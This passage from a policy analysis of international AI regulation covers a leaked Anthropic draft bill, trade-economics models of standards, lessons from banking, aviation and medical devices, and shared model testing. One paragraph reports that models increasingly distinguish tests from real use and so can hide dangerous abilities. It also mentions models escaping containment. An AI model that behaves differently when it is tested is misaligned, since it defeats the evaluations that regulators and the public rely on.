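| Who can tighten standards later | The under secretary, within limits | Congress |

The court would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the company, its users and the public. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use. He also argued that it would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than it is today.

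The rules for evaluators also drew criticism. A producer could choose and pay its own evaluator, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock, who had also criticised the June draft, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Private inspectors would then undercut one another in the way economists worry that governments do.

One argument for the draft's caution is that an official who can stop a model overnight can also do it to punish a company or help its rival. US export controls had already forced Anthropic to withdraw models in 2026, and Hashim reads the draft as the work of a company protecting itself from a capricious executive branch. Hashim also thinks the draft's provisions on company security and on models that escape containment are good.

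Letting a second authority block models catches more dangerous models but also blocks more safe ones. Suppose each of two authorities independently misses one dangerous model in five and wrongly blocks one safe model in twenty. If only one can block models, 20% of dangerous models stay in use. If either can, this falls to 4%, but the share of safe models blocked rises from 5% to almost 10%. In practice, a second authority would help less, because both would rely on many of the same tests and company reports. Still, when a single missed model could kill thousands of people and a wrongful block lasts 45 days, giving a second authority the power to block models is probably worth the extra false alarms.

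In June Anthropic had asked Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Four days after the leak, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company considered the bill's wording on preemption "not precise enough" and would rewrite it. In December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that the team had gone beyond its task and that he hadn't read the draft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

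## Which arrangements between jurisdictions work best?

The evidence best supports a system in which countries agree on a minimum standard for AI models but can set stricter rules and can still check and block models sold in their own markets. Accepting another country's approval saves firms money, but it works poorly when products harm people other than the buyer, and it has failed badly when the approving authority relied too much on the manufacturer. No common minimum exists yet, though governments and companies have signed declarations and tested some models together.

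### Six arrangements

| Arrangement | How it works | Whom it binds | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full harmonisation | All members adopt the same standard | Every firm that sells in a member country | Agreement takes years, and a mistake affects everyone |
| Common minimum | Members agree on a floor and may go higher | Every firm that sells in a member country, with extra duties in stricter ones | Members measure or enforce the floor differently |
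| Mutual recognition | Each member accepts products approved under another member's standard | Each firm, through its home country's rule | Governments gain by keeping the home rule lax |
| Case-by-case equivalence | The importing country decides whether a particular foreign rule is good enough | Foreign firms, through their own country's rule | A court or a political dispute ends it suddenly |
| Control by the country of sale | Each country applies its own rule to everything on sale there | Every seller, several times over if it sells in several countries | Firms repeat work, and small countries can't insist |
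| Club | Members share a standard and restrict firms from countries that don't meet it | Members directly, outsiders through lost sales | Too few countries join, or outsiders form a rival club |

Suppose California tests the San Francisco producer's model and Germany must decide whether to accept the result. Under mutual recognition, Germany accepts it. Under case-by-case equivalence, Germany first compares California's test with its own. Under control by the country of sale, the EU applies its own rules whatever California found, as it does now under the AI Act.

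Mutual recognition moves authority from the country of sale to the country of origin. In practice, governments always attach conditions to it, according to Nicolaidis and Shaffer (2016), in *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes*, so recognition and equivalence are less distinct than they appear in the table. *A welfare analysis of the principle of mutual recognition* finds that recognition also moves the cost of adapting from firms to consumers, who have to work out which products suit them when goods built to different national norms are sold side by side.

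Assessing equivalence carefully can be slow. In 1998 the EU and the United States agreed to work towards accepting each other's inspections of drug factories, but the US Food and Drug Administration did not finish assessing the inspectorates of all 28 EU members until 2019. Equivalence can also end suddenly. The EU's highest court struck down two successive arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, and thousands of companies had to find another legal basis for the transfers.

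### When should a country accept another's standard?

*A Comparative Institutional Analysis of Agreements on Product Standards* (Costinot, 2008) compares mutual recognition with "national treatment", the World Trade Organization principle that a country may set its own standard but must apply it equally to domestic and foreign products. Under national treatment, therefore, the country of sale controls the standard.

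The model has two identical countries with one firm in each, and both firms sell in both countries. A product comes in a cheap version that harms bystanders and a safer version that costs more to make. Governments decide whether to require the safer one. Suppose the keenest customer would pay €100, the cheap version costs nothing to make and the safer version costs €10. Costinot's formulas then give these thresholds:

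| Who decides | Requires the safer version if harm per sale exceeds |
|---|---|
| Both countries together, for their joint benefit | €12.67 |
| The country of sale | €9.50 |
| The country of origin, under mutual recognition | €29.85 |

Under national treatment, the country of sale sets the rules and makes them slightly too strict because it ignores the foreign firm's lost profits. Under mutual recognition, the country of origin sets them and makes them much too lax, because a cheaper product helps its firm win customers abroad and the harm from those exports falls on foreigners. In this example, the excess strictness wastes at most 6% of the two countries' possible gains, while the excess laxity can waste almost a third. Costinot concludes that national treatment is better when countries trade many goods that seriously harm others, and mutual recognition is better when they trade mostly harmless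 ones.

Costinot assumes that the harm stays in the country of sale, but harm from AI misuse often crosses borders. If half the harm from each sale fell on the other country, the country of sale would require the safer version only above €19. That threshold would also be too lax, though still stricter than the country of origin's, which wouldn't change. Cross-border harm is therefore a reason to agree on a minimum standard while keeping control in the country of sale.

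Grossman, McCalman and Staiger (2021), in *The “New” Economics of Trade Agreements*, examine when a trade agreement needs to cover product standards. In their model, people in different countries want different things from a product, and firms pay extra to design separate versions. If a product affects only its buyer, firms choose the best designs without regulation. But governments can write standards that burden foreign firms and so draw production home. Mutual recognition prevents this, as long as each government can approve more than one version of a product. National treatment is not enough, because a rule that applies equally to everyone can still suit local firms better.

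Mutual recognition no longer gives the best result when a product affects people other than its buyers, even if all the harm stays in one country. Firms then adapt their products too little, so governments have to agree on the details of their standards. Grossman and colleagues don't conclude that those standards should be identical, because countries differ in what they value and foreign firms pay more to adapt.

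This suggests treating the medical chatbot's features separately. Germany could safely accept an American standard for how the chatbot displays a patient's appointments, but it has much less reason to accept an American judgement about whether the underlying model would help someone spread a disease.

### How lobbying can spoil an agreement

Cooperation can make rules worse if governments give too much weight to producers' profits. Suppose a safety rule in country A would be worth €12 million to its residents and would cost A's producers €5 million and B's producers €5 million. Because of lobbying, each government counts a euro of its own producers' profits as two. Acting alone, A compares €12 million with €10 million and adopts the rule. If A and B negotiate, they also count the losses of B's producers, so they compare €12 million with €20 million and reject the rule, even though its benefits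 exceed its actual cost of €10 million.

Maggi and Ossa (2023), in *The Political Economy of International Regulatory Cooperation*, show that an international agreement on product standards can leave people worse off than no agreement would. These standards apply to everything sold in a country, wherever it comes from. Producers in both countries want them relaxed, so an agreement unites their lobbies. If the lobbies are strong enough, the agreement deregulates too much.

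The opposite happens with process standards, which govern how a firm works inside its own country. A strict process standard in one country handicaps local producers and helps their foreign rivals, so producers resist it when their government acts alone. They have more reason to accept a joint standard that also binds their rivals. Maggi and Ossa find that agreements on process standards tighten the rules and make people better off when lobbying is strong.

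AI rules include both product standards, such as limits on a model's output to customers, and process standards, such as requirements to protect weights from theft and control tests inside a laboratory. The theory suggests that governments should begin with process standards, where producers' interests do the least damage. The theory also fits statements by heads of AI companies that they would slow down if every competitor did.

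*Harmonization...What Else?* (Maggi and Mrázová, 2024) finds only limited support for the popular complaint that corporate lobbying produces harmful harmonisation, so lobbying is not a general argument against agreements. In the paper's model, an agreement may even be needed to keep countries' rules different.

### Which layer does the agreement cover?

These trade models don't separate producers from deployers, so they leave out the danger that a weak downstream floor lets a producer invest less in safety. In the game by Laufer and colleagues, extended to several countries, that danger grows as more countries share the floor. With two equal countries, a shared downstream floor can reduce safety by up to a third. With ten, products would reach a safety level of 2.75 without regulation, and any shared downstream floor between about 1.6 and 2.75 reduces safety, by up to 42%. The loss can be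 larger because a producer serving ten countries invests more to begin with, so it can cut back more.

This affects the six arrangements differently:

- **Full harmonisation** is the most exposed if it covers only finished products, because it would also forbid any single country from protecting the others with an upstream floor.
- **A common minimum** carries the same risk but leaves room for a correction. If one large country adds a floor for the model, every country that gets the same model benefits.
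- **Mutual recognition** of finished products rewards governments for keeping downstream floors low, and low floors are the ones that can backfire. Recognition of models hands the decision to the producer's home country, which in the earlier two-country example would choose a floor of 0.8 where the importing country would choose 1.06.
- **Equivalence** can miss the problem. Two countries' chatbots may pass the same test even though one country's rule has led the producer to do less and the deployer to do more. An importer has to compare the rules for models as well.
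- **Control by the country of sale** spreads safety if it covers models, as the AI Act does, and can harm other countries if it covers only finished products.
- **A club** with an upstream floor can demand more than any member could alone.

The same game shows how much more a club can demand. Suppose n equal countries buy a model and k of them stay outside the club. If the producer abandons the club, it earns k²/16 + k/8. If it stays and meets the club's upstream floor θ, it earns n(θ + 0.25)/2 − θ². The club can raise its floor until these two amounts are equal.

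| Club members, out of ten countries | Strictest upstream floor before the producer leaves | Compared with no rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.65 | 1.5 times as safe |
| 3 | 4.39 | 1.8 times |
| 5 | 4.80 | 1.9 times |
| 10 | 5.24 | 2.1 times |

Half of the countries have nearly as much leverage as all of them, so a club doesn't need every country to join. But the other half get the safer model without signing anything, so they have little reason to join or to help pay for testing. Restrictions on firms from non-member countries are meant to give those countries more reason to do both. A rival producer that sells only outside the club would reduce the club's leverage, just as it reduced a single country's.

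### Banking: agree on the measurement too

The Basel rules for bank capital set a common minimum that countries may exceed. They show that a shared minimum means little if each firm measures its own risk differently. In 2013 the Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors that writes the rules, asked 32 large banks to assess the same hypothetical loans. According to its *Analysis of Risk-Weighted Assets for Credit Risk in the Banking Book*, the differences in their answers could move a bank's reported capital ratio from a benchmark of 10% to as low as 8% or as high as 12%.

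The committee also checks whether members have written the agreed rules into law. In December 2014 it graded the EU's version "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest grade. The committee couldn't fine the EU or shut its banks out of other markets, and the EU kept the main exceptions that led to that grade.

AI tests already have the measurement problem. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes a Chinese technical standard that requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. But developers assemble the test questions themselves, with at least 500 of each kind, so two companies can both report 95% after asking very different questions. A country that adopted the same percentage without the same questions would therefore have a different standard.

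### Aviation: keep the ability to check

Before 2019, aviation authorities mostly relied on the country that made an aircraft to judge whether it was safe, and did only a limited review themselves. For Boeing's 737 MAX, that meant relying on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had delegated much of the work to Boeing's employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a new flight-control system repeatedly pushed the nose down.

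The FAA asked experts from nine other aviation authorities and NASA to examine how it had certified the aircraft. Their *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019) found that the FAA knew too little about the new system to assess Boeing's work independently, and that Boeing's documents contained no evaluation of the system as a whole. Hadfield and Clark add that the FAA's oversight was badly underfunded, as government inspectors had reported several times before the crashes.

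Other countries stopped deferring to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) over the Boeing 737 MAX. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the EU on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. The European authority did its own assessment and let the aircraft fly again about two months after the FAA did. Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights with it until 2023.

The repeated work was expensive, but those authorities could do it only because they still had the engineers. A country that accepts another's approval of AI models should therefore keep enough experts and access to test a model itself, and the legal power to stop its sale. Countries too small to run their own tests could share a laboratory.

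### Medical devices: who chooses the inspector?

EU countries accept each other's approvals of medical devices, and private certifiers called notified bodies do much of the assessment. The manufacturer picks and pays the certifier. A certifier of this kind may one day assess the Berlin company's chatbot.

The weakness became widely known in 2010, when French authorities discovered that the company Poly Implant Prothèse had filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. A German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, had approved the company's quality system and visited the factory, but it announced its visits in advance and the company hid the evidence. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that the law at the time hadn't generally required certifiers to make surprise visits or examine the devices unless they had evidence of a problem. EU rules adopted that year require certifiers to make a surprise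 visit at least once every five years and require experts from several countries to assess the certifiers.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the choice of inspector can matter. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors by lot, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited polluted less.

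A regulator could assign AI evaluators in the same way and pay them from a fee on producers. This would cost little more than letting producers choose, but it works only if there are enough qualified evaluators. Europe's stricter rules for device certifiers left too few of them to assess every product on time, so the EU had to extend its deadlines.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose a club backed by an international organisation. The organisation would certify whole jurisdictions, and each certified government would regulate its own companies. Members would ban imports of goods that contain, or were made with, AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could stop exporting inputs such as advanced chips to those jurisdictions.

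One arrangement that works is in aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates other countries' aviation authorities. When the FAA downgraded Mexico's authority in May 2021, Mexican airlines couldn't add new flights to the United States until Mexico regained its rating in September 2023. The rating covered the regulator, so the government's failure restricted even careful airlines, which gave Mexican companies a reason to want better supervision.

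Inspectors would have to check what a government does as well as what its laws require. They would need to see how many models the national regulator had examined, what it had found and whether it had ever stopped a release. They would also need a way to detect large training runs that the government hadn't reported, perhaps from records of chips and electricity use. Tracing imports would be even harder, since few companies could prove which AI model had helped to design a part or write its software.

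The greatest difficulty with certifying jurisdictions is political. The Basel Committee gave the EU a poor grade, and the EU faced no consequences. An AI organisation that refused to certify the United States or China would be asking its members to give up products their own companies depend on. Certification looks more practical for smaller countries that might otherwise use lax rules to attract producers.

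### Licensing private regulators

Hadfield and Clark propose that governments set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Producers and deployers would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator of their choice. The regulators would compete on price and convenience, but each would lose its licence if it missed the government's targets. Jack Clark works at Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in how governments supervise AI.

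Licensing private regulators has an unusual advantage across borders, because countries don't have to agree on a standard. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven private regulators of facial recognition. Three check that the training data represent the population, three test the finished system statistically, and one uses panels of people to judge whether the system is fair. Country A licenses all seven, country B rejects the panels, and country C rejects the checks on training data. A company that chooses one of the statistical testers can sell in all three countries under one regulator, although the numerical targets it must meet may differ by country. A small country could license regulators that larger countries have already examined.

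This arrangement resembles case-by-case equivalence, with private regulators in place of foreign governments. It can cover either the model or the finished product. If countries licensed regulators only for finished products, the producer could still cut back on the model's safety.

Governments would have to verify the results themselves, for instance by sampling transactions or attacking a system that a private regulator had passed. That works for frequent errors. A government can compare the rates of wrong doses under two private regulators within months, but engineered epidemics are too rare for such a comparison. For biological weapons, Hadfield and Clark suggest that a group of experts judge whether a regulator's tests justify "high confidence" in a model, which would make oversight depend heavily on those experts.

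Hadfield and Clark also accept that competition between private regulators may fail if only two or three companies build a certain kind of AI, since a regulator that lost one of them as a customer would lose much of its income. Frontier AI has few enough producers for this to matter. The same pressure to please customers weakened Europe's device certifiers. Hadfield and Clark's plan does, however, require every private regulator to have a government licence, a safeguard missing from Anthropic's draft bill.

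### Common technical standards

A more modest proposal leaves laws alone and standardises the information supplied with a model. *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) calls for AI "nutrition labels" that software can read, with agreed measures of bias, energy use and the origin of training data. Each country could apply its own limits to the same figures. The paper compares these labels with the "software bill of materials", a list of a program's components that spread after the US government began requiring it from suppliers. Public buyers could spread AI labels in the same way, without a treaty.

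These labels would help deployers such as the Berlin company compare models. But the three proposed measures don't cover weapons, cyberattacks or escape from human control, so they would do little to reduce the risks that cross borders most easily.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report funded by Google's charitable arm, distinguishes links between technical systems from deliberate overlap between countries' rules. It concludes from cases such as nanotechnology and the internet that countries should agree early on definitions and measurements and build in ways to verify them. The banking evidence supports this advice.

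Someone still has to check that a label is true. Wasi and colleagues point out that ISO 27001, a widely used security standard, covers how a company manages information, whereas an AI label has to describe how a model behaves, which can change with new questions or uses. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021) warn of two common failures in *AI Certification*. A company may earn certification without changing its practice, or change its practice without achieving the intended result. Large companies can also shape a standard to suit their own tools, which burdens smaller rivals.

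### Testing models together

Of these ideas, shared testing has progressed the furthest. Government AI institutes from several countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They published a joint test of AI agents in July 2025 and points of agreement on automated testing in February 2026, according to Qiao and colleagues. Joint tests let countries share a cost that none may want to pay alone, and they address Basel's problem because everyone uses the same method.

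Qiao and colleagues recommend that countries start by comparing methods and running tests together, and only later consider accepting each other's results. Fewer than 40% of the 24 countries they assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for attacking models to find their faults, and fewer than 30% had them for recognising certificates, settling disputes and enforcing rules across borders.

A shared test result is useful only if the institutes know that the producer is selling the same model they tested. A digital fingerprint could show that the weights are the same, but the result would also depend on filters, connected tools and later updates. The producer would therefore have to give the institutes early access and report major changes. Qiao and colleagues describe three levels of checking that could be combined: reading a company's records, testing how its models behave, and using technical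 methods such as hardware that can confirm what is running on it.

Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so even a well-run test may fail to reveal a dangerous ability before release. Ten institutes that use the same test could all miss the same fault. Countries should therefore share their results and methods but keep some tests of their own, which a model or its developer is less likely to anticipate.

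### Cooperation so far

Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The signers promised shutdown mechanisms for models, outside testing "where appropriate" and a system of shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the document is too weak. The signers' reason for acting together is that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

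The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign the Paris Call. Without the two governments, it has no authority over most of the leading producers, although OpenAI and Anthropic have made promises that the US federal government hasn't required of them. It also contains no standard to harmonise, recognise or enforce, so it isn't yet any of the six arrangements. Its best feature is that it deals with models rather than finished products. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, said participants in the Paris talks also backed independent public assessments of advanced models, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

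China has backed a separate body. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose stated aims include safe and fair AI development. Two organisations with different members could still use the same tests. But if each began to restrict producers from the other's member countries, neither would have the leverage of a single large club.

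The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries on 23 November to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A year is very little time to develop a detailed standard. According to Hadfield and Clark, an international effort to harmonise medical-device rules began in 1992 and failed after twenty years, partly because countries couldn't coordinate the necessary legal changes. But a year could be enough to agree on a common form for reporting incidents and a list of dangers that every producer must test for.

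The EU and American states do not appear to formally recognize each other's rules for AI models. SB 53 lets a state office accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule at least as strict as California's, but not with a foreign one. The AI Act lets assessors from outside the EU certify high-risk products if their country has an agreement with the EU, but they must apply EU requirements.

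Regulators could sensibly start by accepting the same incident reports. A developer that reports a serious incident to California could send the same report to the EU's AI Office, as long as it meets the shorter of the two deadlines. Each regulator could still investigate for itself, so a mistake by one wouldn't bind the other. They should accept each other's judgement that a model is safe only after both have tested the same models and compared results.
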